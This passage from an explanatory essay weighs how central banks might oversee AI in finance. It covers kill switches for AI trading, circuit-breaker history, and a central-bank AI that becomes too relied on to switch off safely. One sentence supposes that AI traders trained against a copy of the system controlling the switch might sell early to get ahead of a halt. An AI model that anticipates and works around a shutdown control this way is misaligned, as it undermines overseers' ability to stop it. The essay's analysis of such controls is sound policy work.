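Zhang and colleagues suggest that audits and records of agents' objectives could supply some of the missing information. But a tax office that could read what people tell their agents about money, tiredness and family would learn far more about them than their incomes. Random checks on how platforms instruct their agents would be less intrusive and would reveal cases like Ana's, but they wouldn't help Bea, whose agent has misunderstood her.

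### What a kill switch would do

Central banks' warnings in 2026 were mostly about private AI. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations and that it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that its approach was "wait-and-see". The Bank is also a partner in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will observe LLMs acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. In November, Cornelia Holthausen of the ECB warned that rapid technological advances pose several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

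The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, made the best-known proposal on 30 September. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) describes it as a kill switch, but the passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) are less specific. Bailey was worried about advanced models that improve themselves, and wanted developers to test them before and after release so that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought formal regulation might follow but should not come first.

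In June, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research and did not propose a design.

Halting AI trading could calm a market or make it worse, depending on what the AI systems are doing at the time. Suppose investors want to sell $10 billion of bonds in an hour, AI-run funds are ready to buy $6 billion and other buyers would take $3 billion. If officials stop the AI funds, the bonds without a buyer rise from $1 billion to $7 billion, and the price falls much further. If the AI funds are instead selling because of a shared mistake, stopping them helps. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the same kinds of LLM steadied the market or disrupted it depending on the commentary they read. Officials would have only minutes to work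 out which the AI funds were doing.

Traders would also anticipate the halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before the next limit, the market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. American exchanges, whose limits are further apart, paused trading four times in March 2020 and never reached the second limit. Halts don't always cause a rush to sell, but a badly placed limit can. AI traders that had practised on a copy of the system controlling the switch might start selling even earlier.

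A kill switch could also have unintended effects. Members of the Bank of England consortium asked what would happen if shutting down an AI system also blocked payments across the financial system. They offered no data, but the concern is stronger for an AI policymaker than for a single fund. The VoxEU column describes a danger that grows as BoB does well year after year. The bank relies on it more and spends less on alternatives, until switching it off would endanger critical systems. The column concludes that an AI in charge of the stability of the whole system needs a kill switch "but probably will not get one".

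That seems too pessimistic for interest rates. If a central bank switched off an AI that set them, the last rate could stay in force for a few weeks while a committee took over, provided the bank had kept a committee that still knew how to set rates. Emergency loans to banks and running payments can't wait that long. A central bank that delegated those could switch the AI off for one ordinary day each month and have its staff do the work. The bank would lose some efficiency, but it would find out whether its staff could take over before it had to depend on them in a crisis.
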